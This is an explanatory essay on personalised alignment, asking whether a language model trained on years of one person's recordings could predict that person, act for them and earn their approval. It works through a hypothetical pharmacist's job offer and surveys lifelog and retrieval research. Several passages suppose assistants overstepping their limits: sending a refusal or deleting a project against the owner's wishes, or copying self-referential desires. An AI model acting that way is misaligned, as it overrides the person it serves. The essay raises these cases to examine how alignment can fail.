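# Could a language model be perfectly aligned with one person after years of observing them?

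## What it would mean for a model to be aligned with one person

Personalised alignment is the attempt to make a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, serve the preferences of one particular person. Most work on alignment aims for a model whose behaviour suits nearly everybody who uses it. In the extreme case of personalised alignment, which is a useful thought experiment, someone agrees to let a system record them for years, and a model with ample computing power learns from the records to predict that person and act for them. Could such a model become perfectly aligned with them?

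Partial versions of this are already on sale or in use. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He first used it to help with drafting, then let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees because he could not meet them all himself. Fast Company's *I met my AI twin—and now I'm in an existential crisis* covers Sentience, a start-up that builds a similar double from a customer's emails, Slack messages and notes. According to the founder's own bot, the long-term aim is a twin that can "eventually operate on your behalf".

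A *personal model* is a language model adapted to one person so that it can predict that person or act for them. A *digital twin* is a personal model whose only task is to answer as the person would. Answering as someone would can be very different from acting for them.

### One job offer, three standards

Suppose an assistant has observed Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, for five years. On a Wednesday, a hospital in another city offers her the post of chief pharmacist and asks for an answer by noon on Friday. Ruth is on a boat off Svalbard, and nobody can reach her until Sunday. The assistant can write from her email account, so it can accept, decline, ask for more time, or do nothing and let the offer lapse.

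The records contain two earlier offers. Both times Ruth hesitated for a few days, declined, and told her sister some months later that she had lost her nerve. The records also describe an evening last spring when she was furious with the assistant for moving a dental appointment without asking her.

The simplest standard is *prediction*, which requires the model to predict what Ruth would choose. Judging by her record, she would probably decline, so a model that predicts that she will decline does well by this standard, whether or not declining is good for her.

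The *action* standard requires the model to do what Ruth wants done. On Friday morning, she may want an assistant to do something different from what she would choose at her own desk. Given the dental appointment, she most likely wants it to explain that she is travelling and ask for three more days.

Another standard is *endorsement*, which a model meets if Ruth would approve of what it does after reflecting with adequate information. Her considered preferences may differ from what she chooses today. Her remarks to her sister are some evidence that, on reflection, she would want the job. A tool can aim at this standard without imitating anyone. Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* sketches systems that warn users who are close to a choice they might badly regret, then coach them in working out what they really want. Such a tool would have been most useful to Ruth in the few days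 before her second refusal.

A model can meet one standard and fail another. If a digital twin that predicted Ruth perfectly controlled her mailbox, it would send the refusal she would have sent, and she would come home to find that a program had turned down a job for her. An assistant that always asks for an extension when a deadline falls during her absence would do what she wants without understanding her or predicting what she would do. If Ruth had typed "say no to anything that comes in" before she left, after a bad week, declining would arguably be what she wants done, but it might also be the third refusal she comes to regret. Accepting could also fail the endorsement standard, which covers the model's conduct as well as the result, because she might be glad of the job but appalled at how she got it.

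### What "perfect" would mean for each

Perfect prediction means making the best possible forecast of Ruth's choices, which will still sometimes be wrong because people are not fully consistent. If she would decline seven times in ten in exactly the same circumstances, the perfect forecast is a 70 per cent chance that she declines. A model that predicts refusal every time will be wrong three times in ten, and learning more about her would not reduce that error. Researchers estimate this inconsistency using test-retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again, usually two weeks later.

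For action, the yardstick is regret. Suppose that Ruth has a reward function R, a numerical description of how good each outcome is for her. Let a be what the assistant does, and a* what it would have done had it known R. Then

regret = E[R | a*] − E[R | a],

where E stands for the average over the ways things might turn out. With invented numbers: if asking for time is worth 10 to her, accepting 6 and declining 3, then an assistant that declines has a regret of 7. Perfect action is zero regret.

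Under the formula, an assistant can have zero regret without fully knowing R, since any estimate that ranks asking for time first leads to the same email. Zero regret does not guarantee a good result either. The hospital may refuse to wait, but an assistant that knew R would have taken the same risk. The formula also depends on the large assumption that Ruth has a stable R.

Perfect endorsement would mean that Ruth would approve of everything the model did for her if she thought it over with adequate information. This is the hardest of the three to check, because nobody can directly observe what she would conclude. If she says "fine" on Sunday evening, that is evidence of approval, but she may be tired, or relieved not to have had to choose.

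### What a language model is, and how it comes to fit anyone

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After "Thank you for the offer. I am", it might give 40 per cent to "delighted" and 15 per cent to "afraid". Billions of adjustable numbers, called the model's weights, determine these probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, p(w₁, …, w_T) = ∏ p(w_t | w_<t), where w_<t is all the text before word t. The model writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating. It can also act by writing a command that other software carries out, such as one to send an email.

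The weights come from *pretraining*. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust the weights to make the word that came next slightly more probable. The usual penalty for error is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. So the training target is already the prediction standard, but applied to writers in general rather than to Ruth.

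*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and changes the weights again. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, by training on pairs of instructions and good responses. They could also use it to shift the model towards Ruth, by training on her five years of correspondence. *Retrieval* does not change the weights. Instead, software searches a store of records and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, next to the question. On Friday morning, a good search would find the two refusals and the talks with her sister. A poor search that matches keywords might return every email containing the word "offer", including supermarket promotions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford, lists both methods among the current ways to personalise a model,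 along with the simplest, describing the user in the prompt. It does not call any of them the best, because the choice depends on the data, the computing budget and how much personalisation someone needs.

Commercial assistants usually go through one more stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons to give high scores to the kind of response people preferred. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Ziems and colleagues recount that researchers first showed this worked in simple robotics and Atari games in 2017, moved on to summaries in 2020, and by 2022 were applying it to chat and question answering. The reward model corresponds to R in Ruth's case, but it summarises many people's judgements, which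 may not include hers.

### Where the idea comes from

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) gives an early formal statement of personalised alignment, which it defines as adapting a model's output to the individual user. It adds the user to the formula above, so p(w_t | w_<t) becomes p(w_t | w_<t, U_i), where U_i stands for user i. For Ruth, this makes "afraid" more likely and "delighted" less likely.

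The definition does not specify what goes into U_i. Kirk and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the user would approve of the result on reflection, and they give this warning especially for models that learn from implicit signals, such as cues in conversation, rather than stated preferences. The warning applies here because five years of observation yields mostly implicit signals.

One response is to base U_i on something other than behaviour. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts from a person's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a psychological survey of what people hold important, and adapts the model to that profile through prompts, changes to its internal activations and fine-tuning. A profile might show that Ruth ranks achievement above security, which no one could infer from her refusals. The model would still have to work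 out a lot to get from that ranking to an email to the hospital.

Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, goes much further. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, began the piece in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. He proposes to drop the universal assistant persona and train a model to emulate a single user's personality, values and preferences. The starting point is the principal-agent problem: an agent has interests of its own, which differ from those of the person it acts for, the principal. His remedy is to make the two as nearly the same as possible. The model trains on everything available about the principal, learns to predict what they would say, and uses those predictions to plan and to judge its own work. Where it is unsure, it asks, and then it trains on the answer so as not to need the same question again. If the emulation captures someone's personality, values and preferences,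 he argues, they can trust it as much as they trust themselves. (He calls the result a digital twin, but since it also acts, it is a personal model in the wider sense.)

This thesis combines the three standards, since good prediction should lead to good action and the principal should endorse what a copy of them does. Much of the criticism on LessWrong, the forum where readers discussed *Guardian Angels*, amounts to separating the standards again. One commenter imagines an agent that deletes a project because it correctly predicts that the owner will never finish it and needs the disk space, even though the owner wants to keep it. Another points out that a copy of someone's values is not automatically their ally, because many preferences refer to the person who has them. Ruth wants to be chief pharmacist herself, but a program that copied this desire literally would want the post for itself.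 These examples are hypothetical and are little evidence of how often a real system would go wrong, but they show that accurate prediction does not by itself produce the right action.

Gwern promises output like the principal's "but with higher quality", and the same commenter replies that this phrase contains nearly the whole alignment problem. This is probably the most damaging point. A faithful copy of Ruth would decline and a better one might accept, but her past choices don't settle which changes count as improvements. A third reader asks whether the model should find a betting addict better odds or help her stop, and what it should do for somebody who is losing their faith, who would want help to stay at one time and help to leave at another. Gwern's answer is that the principal decides, by correcting the model and answering its questions. Under his scheme, a model that never asks questions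 shouldn't be trusted.

He writes that asking can bring the model to more than 99 per cent autonomy, but not to the roughly 100 per cent that a solution to the long-term alignment problem would need. This is a conjecture. He rates his confidence in the essay as "possible", and in the summer of 2026 he was still exploring the simplest prototype, a model fine-tuned on his own writing. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't account for how important each decision is. An assistant that settles ninety-nine of Ruth's emails and keeps the hundredth for her comes close to meeting it, though the hundredth may well be the one from the hospital. In an ordinary week she can answer when the assistant asks, but while she is off Svalbard it has only the records to go on.

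## What years of observation record, and what more compute can extract

Five years of records could reveal a lot about Ruth, depending on what they include. A microphone would have recorded what she said and what people said to her. Her messages are already text, so they are easy to store. Software on her computer could log the screen, including the job advertisements she opened and closed again. Her phone would supply her location, and her bank would supply her purchases. A camera on her lapel would record the scene in front of her, and a wristband would record her heart rate and sleep.

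Each stream alone is weak evidence about the job. The wristband might show that she slept badly after both earlier offers, but dread and excitement both keep people awake. The phone might show that, a month after she turned down the second offer, she spent a Sunday afternoon walking around the hospital that made it. The walk is stronger evidence when combined with what she told her sister.

### How much text a life produces

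A language model takes in everything as tokens, so they are the natural unit for a data budget. Speech is the easiest stream to estimate. The psychologists Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl combined 22 studies from 2005 to 2019, in which 2,197 people wore a recording device. Fortune (2026) gives their newest average as 12,792 spoken words a day, down from 15,959 in an estimate of 2007. (They also put the decline at 338 words a day with each passing year. Over 14 years that makes about 4,700 words, more than the gap between the two averages, so today's figure may well be lower. For a rough budget it hardly matters.)

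At four tokens to three words, an average person speaks about 17,000 tokens a day, 6.2 million a year and 62 million in ten years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Ten years of one person's speech would be one part in 240,000 of that.

People differ enormously in how much they talk, though. According to the University of Arizona's *Do women talk more than men?*, the quietest participant in a related analysis spoke about 100 words a day and the most talkative more than 120,000. Over a decade, that would come to half a million tokens for the quietest man and nearly 600 million for the most talkative participant. A personal model of the quietest man would have to rely on the other streams of data.

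*LogToPersona*, a 2026 paper by Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues at Samsung, gives an average of 29,700 tokens a day for phone activity, based on logs that a language model wrote to fit invented people. The number of tokens a camera adds depends on how often it takes a picture and how many tokens the model uses for each one. The last row of this budget assumes one image every 30 seconds for 16 waking hours, at 500 tokens an image.

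| Stream | Tokens a day | Tokens a year | Tokens in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own speech | 17,000 | 6.2 million | 62 million |
| Phone activity | 30,000 | 11 million | 108 million |
| Wearable camera | 960,000 | 350 million | 3.5 billion |

Together, the three are about 1/4,000 the size of the Llama 3 corpus, and they consist almost entirely of pictures of places like Ruth's kitchen. A personal model therefore has to start from a model that learned language, and most of what it knows about people, from everyone else.

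Gwern expects each user to supply billions of tokens, but that count includes synthetic text that software would make by reworking the originals, which adds no new facts about the person. He also argues that the main ways people differ, such as personality and moral values, may take only kilobits to describe, or a few thousand yes-or-no answers. If so, 62 million tokens of speech are far more than enough, as long as they contain those answers. This seems plausible for broad traits but less so for particulars, such as which colleague Ruth would refuse to work under, and a decision about a job can depend on one of those.

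Few real recordings of this kind are open to researchers. *Personalized Graph-Empowered Large Language Model for Proactive Information Access* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the limited supply of personal lifelogs as an obstacle to building systems that help people remember. One available archive comes from the Lifelog Search Challenge, a yearly contest to find particular moments in a person's lifelog. The 2022 contest used more than 700,000 images from one person who wore a camera for about 18 months, or some 1,300 images a day. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that lifelog benchmarks typically test retrieval or question answering. The archive shows that a person can record their life for 18 months, but not whether a model could predict that person from the images.

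### Ordinary days repeat, and large decisions are rare

Much of what Ruth's recorder stores on Tuesday repeats what it stored on Monday. Alajrami and colleagues tested how much of this kind of repetition a model needs to infer a phone owner's occupation, sleep schedule, spending habits and similar attributes from one day's log. They deleted every entry that closely resembled an earlier one, which shortened the average log by 61 per cent, and nine models did about as well as they had on the full logs. Ministral 14B scored 77.3 out of 100 on full logs and 77.5 on the shortened ones. When half the entries were deleted at random instead, its score fell to 74.0, presumably because some of the lost entries were unique. The logs were synthetic, generated by a language model, and real days may be more or less repetitive.

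Gwern thinks passive records suffer from a "curse of exploration". Daily life is highly predictable, so a log of it soon adds little information about a person's deeper properties. People spend little time doing unusual things, and even less answering strange hypothetical questions or examining their own preferences. He still thinks lifelogs are useful for starting a personal model quickly and keeping it up to date with little effort.

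A simple formula shows how severe the problem is for large decisions. Suppose that a kind of situation turns up at random, r times a year on average. In a short stretch of time dt, the chance that it does not turn up is 1 − r·dt. Multiplying these chances together over T years gives

P(never seen in T years) = exp(−rT).

If an event happens on average once in 20 years, r is 0.05, and five years of recording will miss it with probability exp(−0.25), or 78 per cent. Ten years will miss it with probability 61 per cent. Ruth would have to wear the recorder for 60 years to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it even once. If an event happens on average once a year, five years of recording will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time.

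Events this rare can still matter to an assistant because there are many kinds of them. If 40 kinds of decision each arise once in 20 years, Ruth will face about two of them every year. After five years of recording, nearly four in five of the ones she faces will be of a kind missing from her records. The formula also assumes that r stays constant, and for many large decisions it doesn't. People tend to decide about a parent's care, a divorce or retirement at particular ages, so a log of Ruth's late thirties is even less likely to contain these decisions than the formula suggests.

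Observing an event once or twice doesn't settle much either. Ruth has declined both of the offers on record. If the assistant began by treating every rate of refusal from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, two refusals would raise its best estimate to 75 per cent, but the range that holds 90 per cent of the probability would still run from 37 to 98 per cent. Someone who declines slightly less than half the time could easily have produced the same record.

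The model can still reason from small choices to large ones. If Ruth volunteers to chair a meeting, or lets someone else present her audit, that is evidence about how she would feel running a department. But it is hard to check how well this works for her, because the log contains so few large decisions to test it against.

### What a recorder misses

Even a complete recording leaves out most of what Ruth thinks. She may have composed an acceptance in her head on the bus and dropped the idea before she got home. She may have spent a year wondering whether to leave pharmacy altogether and never mentioned it, to avoid worrying her husband.

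The log also omits options that nobody offered her. If no university ever invited her to teach, five years of data contain no decision about teaching, even though she might have gladly accepted. Other choices are in the log, but she made them out of financial need or duty rather than preference. If she works every other weekend to pay the mortgage, her shifts look the same as those of a pharmacist who enjoys quiet Saturdays. A wider recording would help only if it captured some trace of the constraint, such as mortgage payments on her bank statements.

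The record would also have gaps for practical reasons. A hospital is unlikely to let a pharmacist record conversations with patients, so the microphone would be off for most of her working day. Those hours would be among the most relevant to a decision about a job in pharmacy.

A recorder also affects the person who wears it. The studies behind the speech estimates reduced this problem by sampling. According to the British Psychological Society, participants wore a device that recorded short bursts of sound at intervals, and they didn't know exactly when it was recording. The researchers counted the words in each burst and scaled up to a whole day. Sampling works for counting words, but it could miss a single conversation with Ruth's sister that an assistant needs to learn from. The assistant's recorder would therefore have to run all the time, and Ruth would know that it was always recording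 her.

Ruth might stop noticing the recorder after a month, but her sister might stay aware of it and save certain subjects for walks without phones. Ruth might also switch it off before a quarrel or a talk about money. Losing these conversations is worse than losing the same number of hours at random, because they are the most useful to the model.

She would also know that the recordings train an assistant that will act for her, which gives her a reason to perform for it. She might say aloud in the car that she would love to run a department, partly to teach the assistant and partly to persuade herself. It would be impossible to tell from the audio alone how honest the remark was.

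Recording has one clear advantage over asking people about their lives afterwards, because people leave things out. Chang and colleagues use a collection of personal stories that people wrote twice, with a gap in between. Of the 3,285 events labelled in the first versions, 1,897 (58 per cent) are missing from the second. Some writers may have left out events that bored them, so the figure may overstate forgetting, but only 24 of the retold events contradict the earlier version. A log of Ruth's life would keep many details that she could no longer supply in an interview, perhaps including what she said in the hour after each offer arrived.

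### Where a forecast goes wrong

More computing power cannot restore a conversation missing from the log. Splitting a forecast's error into parts helps show what more computing power can do.

Let Y be what Ruth does, X the situation she is in, D the records, and θ everything about her that affects her choice, which nobody observes directly. The model's forecast of Y is q, and the best forecast anyone could make from D and X is p. The penalty for a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what she actually did, so a confident mistake is penalised heavily. Language models minimise the same penalty in pretraining, apart from the choice of units.

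On average, q costs more than p by an amount called the divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which is zero only when the two forecasts agree. The cost of p can be split again, since some of it would disappear if the forecaster learned θ and the rest would remain. This gives

average penalty = H(Y | X, θ) + I(Y; θ | X, D) + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

H(Y | X, θ) is the cost of Ruth's own inconsistency. I(Y; θ | X, D) is the cost of missing evidence, meaning what a finite record leaves uncertain about her. The divergence is the cost of the model's failure to use the evidence it has. (The split holds if the old records would tell nothing more to someone who already knew θ and X.)

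Suppose Ruth's records make it equally likely that she declines such offers nine times in ten or five times in ten. The best forecast is then a 70 per cent chance of refusal, with an average penalty of 0.88 bits. Someone who knew her true rate would still have an average penalty of 0.73 bits. That 0.73 comes from her inconsistency, and the other 0.15 from missing evidence. A model that gives too much weight to the two refusals and forecasts 90 per cent has an average penalty of 1.10 bits, and the extra 0.22 comes from its poor use of the evidence. Unlimited computing power could reduce the model's penalty from 1.10 to 0.88. Reducing it further would take more evidence about Ruth, and nothing could reduce it below 0.73.

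The floor depends on what counts as the situation, so it isn't entirely fixed. If Ruth tends to decline things after a bad night, that pattern will look like randomness in a model without sleep data. Adding data from the wristband makes the bad night part of X, and some of the apparent randomness becomes predictable. A new kind of sensor can therefore lower the floor, which another year of the same log can't do.

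So compute directly reduces only the errors that come from using evidence badly. Gwern's case for personal models rests partly on two ways compute can help indirectly. One is by choosing better questions, which supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose the assistant wants to find the lowest salary Ruth would accept, to within one part in 64 of the plausible range. Six well-chosen questions are enough if she answers consistently, because each cuts the range in half. If the assistant instead waited for job offers at random salaries, it would need well over a hundred to be as precise.

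The other way is to draw on knowledge of other people. A model trained on thousands of accounts of people turning down promotions can infer more from two refusals and a remark to a sister than a model trained only on Ruth. If D means her log alone, these accounts supply some of the missing evidence. If D also includes the pretraining corpus, they were already in D, and the model is using them better. Compute then shrinks only one part of the error, but that part may be large, since the unused part of all human writing may be very large. However, other people's stories show only what someone like Ruth would probably do, and if she is unusual among people like her, only evidence about her will reveal it.

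### Accuracy against length of history

Accuracy should keep rising as a person's history gets longer if missing evidence is the main obstacle, but level off early if most of the history is repetition. Several groups have measured how accuracy changes with the length of the history, though none used anything like five years of one person's whole life.

BehaviorBench comes closest to testing how well models predict real decisions. Yang and colleagues at Salesforce reconstructed the trading records of 2,000 accounts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as elections and interest-rate decisions. A language model predicts which side of a bet an account will end up on or, in a second task, whether the account's next transaction will be a purchase or a sale. Without the account's history, accuracy is 53 per cent on both tasks, little better than a coin toss. With it, the best model,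 GPT-5.4, reaches 73 per cent on final positions and 75 per cent on single trades.

To see how much history this takes, they varied its length for 100 of the accounts. Accuracy on final positions rose sharply from no history to a modest amount. Very long histories could lower it when the model worked from a written summary of the account, because the model's estimates of how strongly the owner was committed became less accurate. This is probably because a short summary can't hold years of mixed behaviour. On single trades, however, models that read the raw sequence of past trades kept improving with more history and did best with all of it.

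The same benchmark shows roughly what a stronger model adds. Accuracy in predicting single trades from raw history rises from 60 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano to 72 for GPT-5.4 mini and 75 for GPT-5.4. On final positions, Gemma 3 12B, an open model small enough for a good home computer, gets 70.2 per cent from raw history, against 70.8 for GPT-5.4. So the history contained plenty of evidence about single trades that weak models failed to use, while something other than model strength may limit accuracy on final positions. Yang and colleagues distinguish "interface failure", where the evidence exists but the model doesn't get it in a usable form, from "observability failure", where the choice depends on constraints or plans that the record doesn't contain. GPT-5.4 made many of the same mistakes whether it worked from raw history, a summary or the records of similar accounts. This fits observability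 failure, although it could also reflect a weakness common to all three set-ups.

Betting accounts are an odd stand-in for people, since one person can own several, several people can share one, and some are run by bots. Yang and colleagues stopped their data at the end of 2025 because trading volume jumped in January 2026, plausibly as more automated traders arrived. Betting also provides hundreds of similar decisions with a clear record of each, which Ruth's life lacks.

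A recommender system, the software that picks what to show someone next, faces an easier version of the problem. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, measured how Meta's predictions of likes, comments and shares improve when the system keeps more of a user's past encounters with posts or videos. They use normalised entropy, a measure of error related to the penalty above. Keeping 26 events reduced it by 0.06 per cent, 76 events by 0.10, 135 by 0.13 and 240 by 0.17. A power law fits these four points:

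gain (in per cent) = 0.0131 × L^0.468,

where L is the number of events. Doubling the history multiplies the gain by about 1.4, and doubling the gain takes 4.4 times as much history. The curve bends but shows no ceiling.

The gains look tiny partly because they measure only what this new kind of history adds to the ordinary information the system already had about each user. The power law describes histories of at most 30 days, and not many users change jobs or have a baby in a stretch of 240 events. There is therefore no good reason to believe the formula's result for ten years, which is a gain of about 1.6 per cent from nearly 29,000 events at the study's average rate.

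The clearest evidence of a plateau comes from Alipay, the Chinese payment service. In *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on users' payment records and tested how well the results sorted users for purposes such as marketing and risk control. Extending the history from 30 days to 60 brought a clear gain, but extending it from 60 to 120 brought little, which they attribute to recurring payments and habitual purchases. Enlarging the model from 50 million to 200 million weights also improved accuracy. From 200 million to 400 million, the model fitted its training data better but its test accuracy barely changed, because the extra capacity had gone into the details of repeated purchases.

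A further experiment in the same work makes this result weaker support for Gwern's view of passive logs than it first appears. Dou and colleagues compressed each user's history into a short series of codes that keep the distinctive parts and drop the repetition, then trained the same kind of model on the codes. Raw and compressed histories did about equally well up to about 64 days. Beyond that, the compressed histories did better, and their lead grew with the length of the history. The older records must therefore have contained useful evidence that the model trained on raw histories failed to use, so at least part of the plateau at 60 days came from a fault in the method. Even 400 million weights is very small for a language model, so a much larger one might find some of this evidence without the compression.

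Larger models don't always do better, however. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 language models 12 weeks of app records for each of 150 synthetic users, modelled on real logs, and asked for personalised answers to everyday requests. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With the complete log, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 2.56, 2.60 and 2.42, so the largest did worst. Models did better when the researchers gave them only the relevant records, which nobody could do for Ruth's assistant without already knowing what matters. The best average score rose from 3.90 with the full log to 4.07 with only the relevant records. If the grader is reliable, the remaining gap to 5 comes from how well the models use evidence they have already been given.

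"More data" can mean a longer history of one person or data on more people, and the two are easy to confuse. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, Abdou (2026) trained ten recommenders on samples from 11 public datasets, with up to 100 million interactions, and found no general point at which improvement stopped. About three-quarters of the test series did best at their largest sample. This doesn't show that Ruth should keep recording, because each user's share of the data was the same in every sample. A larger sample therefore gave the system both longer histories and more information about other users, and the improvement could have come from either.

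Dou and colleagues varied the number of users and the number of days separately. Adding users helped up to about 30 million, and adding days helped up to about 60, after which the gains were marginal. A model somebody else trained can already include data from 30 million strangers, but each extra day of Ruth's own history takes a day to collect. The longest history in the Alipay comparison of raw records was four months, so we can only guess how much a fifth year of her history would add to the first four. Measuring that would require following the same people for years, lengthening each record a year at a time, and scoring forecasts of decisions as large as the one in her inbox.

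## Storing a person in a model by retrieval and fine-tuning

Suppose the recorder did catch something important for Friday's decision. The first of Ruth's two refusals came three years ago, when a hospital two hours away offered her a promotion. Her father had just had his second fall, and she turned the job down to stay near him, though she may also have lost her nerve, as she later told her sister. Her reply to the hospital didn't mention her father, but that evening in the kitchen she told her husband, "I'm not being two hours away the next time he goes down." If her father still lives nearby, this remark is probably more relevant to the new offer than anything else in the log.

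The remark is twelve words in five years of audio. The assistant can store it and search for it later, include its gist in a written profile that the model reads every time, or update the model's weights by training on it.

### Searching for the right record

Retrieval starts long before anyone asks a question. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into text, and other software cuts the text into pieces, perhaps one conversation each. A small neural network, the embedding model, converts each piece into a list of several hundred numbers, and its training makes texts on similar subjects come out with similar lists. When the offer arrives, the same network converts the question q and scores it against every stored piece s:

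score(q, s) = E(q) · E(s) / (|E(q)| |E(s)|),

where E stands for the list of numbers. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The software then passes the top few pieces, often five or ten, to the language model. An older method, BM25, does without the network and counts shared words, giving rare words more weight.

Both methods search for text that resembles the question. A query about a post as chief pharmacist would bring up job advertisements, the two refusal emails and a long conversation about a colleague's promotion. The remark in the kitchen wasn't about work, so it would rank below hundreds of conversations in which Ruth complained about the rota.

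*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests for this failure with 1,936 requests whose best answer depends on something about the user that the request doesn't mention. For example, someone might ask for a good workout routine, having revealed their age only in a conversation about something else. To make the revealing conversations hard to find, the researchers picked those that least resembled the request and hid them among conversations that were on the same topic as the request but contained nothing about the user.

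With 200 conversations to search, an ordinary embedding search placed a relevant one in its top five 27 per cent of the time. For the 895 hardest requests, which depend on the user's age, location or religion, the figure was 0.7 per cent, lower than the 2.5 per cent expected from picking five conversations at random. The best system tested on these requests, which summarises past conversations and searches the summaries, reached 3.2 per cent.

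Many systems then have a stronger model reread the candidates and reorder them. Okite and colleagues included the relevant conversation among 30 candidates, but on the hard requests GPT-5.4 mini placed it in the top ten only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random ordering. Telling the model to look for anything that would change the answer, even if it was off topic, raised its rate to 12 per cent. The same instruction raised Qwen-3.5-27B's rate from 13 to 35 per cent, which is roughly chance.

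The researchers chose these cases to defeat similarity search, so the figures are weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use. But earlier tests could hardly have detected the problem. In three of the four older benchmarks that Okite and colleagues examined, the relevant conversation was more similar to the question than a random one at least 91 per cent of the time.

With ample computing power, the assistant could skip the search and put the whole history in the model's input. Okite and colleagues tried this too, using only the user's side of each conversation. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-27B:

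| What the model received | Average input (tokens) | Share of answers that suited the user |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | – | 0.461 |
| 200 conversations | 36,530 | 0.475 |
| 50 conversations | 9,325 | 0.490 |
| 10 conversations | 1,972 | 0.542 |
| 5 conversations | 1,021 | 0.603 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 502 | 0.744 |
| The fact itself, stated outright | – | 0.954 |

The longest of these histories equals about two days of Ruth's speech, a seventh of what the model can accept. Yet the model did barely better with that history in its input than with no history. Gemini 3 Flash benefited more from the history, scoring 0.572 with 50 conversations and 0.427 with none. All four models in this part of the test were small or fast, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better. The users were also synthetic, and a language model graded the answers, although its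 grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 100.

The gap between 0.744 and 0.954 comes from failures of inference, not search. The model had the right conversation but often failed to draw the right conclusion from it. When a request depended on the user's religion, Qwen answered suitably 42 per cent of the time if it had the conversation that revealed the religion, and every time if it was told the religion directly. Ruth's assistant would need a longer chain of inference. From a remark about a fall, it would have to work out that she didn't want to live far from her father, that the new city is too far away, and that this may still matter to her.

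In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 100 synthetic users. They wrote four ways a user might reveal the same preference, from a direct statement to hints spread over several conversations. Models followed the preferences less well as the history grew longer and the hints became subtler. It was even harder to apply a preference to a new situation, such as inferring that someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics would like eco-friendly cleaning products. Ruth's remark is a hint of this kind, and the job offer is a new situation.

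The assistant could improve retrieval by searching for more than the question itself. It could first list reasons why people turn down good jobs, such as money, a partner's work, children's schools or a parent's health, and then search for each. The search about a parent's health might well find the conversation in the kitchen. This is a good use for extra computing power, since a hundred searches take little more of it than one. Gwern objects that retrieval struggles with "unknown unknowns", and the list would contain only reasons the model generated. If Ruth had promised a former boss never to work for a certain hospital group, the assistant probably wouldn't search for that.

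Retrieving more records raises the chance of including the right one, but the extra records can make the output worse. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, gave Qwen3.5-9B up to ten of a user's past records for six tasks, such as tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines. An overall quality index rose from 96.2 with no records to 98.7 with five, then fell to 97.9 with ten. The share of cases in which the records made the output worse than it was with none rose from 13.2 per cent with one record to 23.2 per cent with five and 31.7 per cent with ten.

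Liu and colleagues trained a small controller to add records one at a time and stop when another would not help enough to justify including it, so it can use none. They do not claim that five records is the best number in general. The controller beat the eight other methods on all six tasks while supplying an average of about 510 tokens of records, compared with 931 for ordinary embedding search.

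A person's own records raised the log-probability of the correct output by 0.041 per token, and closely matched records from other people raised it by 0.024. More than half of the gain therefore came from showing the model an example of the task, regardless of who wrote it.

### Writing a profile in advance

With a written profile, a model can make inferences about a person before the assistant needs them. Every night, a model could read the day's records and revise a page or two about Ruth, which the software would then add to the input with every request. If the page includes the line "turned down a promotion to stay near her father", the assistant doesn't have to find or interpret the remark. This is close to the condition in which Qwen scored 0.954.

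Choosing what to keep in a profile is difficult. Five years of Ruth's speech come to about 31 million tokens, so a 2,000-token profile keeps about one in 15,000, and the model has to select them before anyone asks a question. It might shorten the line about her father to "values family", which is true of most people and doesn't help with a question about a job in another city. It might also write "has turned down two promotions" and leave out the reason. That would make Ruth look unambitious, and an assistant that read it on Friday might do worse than one with no profile.

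One remedy is to write a long general profile and then shorten it for each type of task. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model learn written instructions for shortening the profile. The model tried a set of instructions on 20 examples, read a report of what had gone wrong, revised the instructions and tried again. Across 13 tasks and three models, the shortened profiles did better than the full ones in 33 of 39 combinations and better than BM25 retrieval in 36. On average, they scored 3.8 points higher than the full profiles and were 22.8 per cent as long.

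An audit of one of the datasets found that the full profiles supported 97.5 per cent of the claims in the shortened ones. The shortened profiles kept 83.3 per cent of the evidence that the tasks needed. This loss is in addition to anything lost when a model first turned the raw history into a profile. The researchers made each test user by merging the histories of two compatible people, so removing irrelevant material may help less with a single real person.

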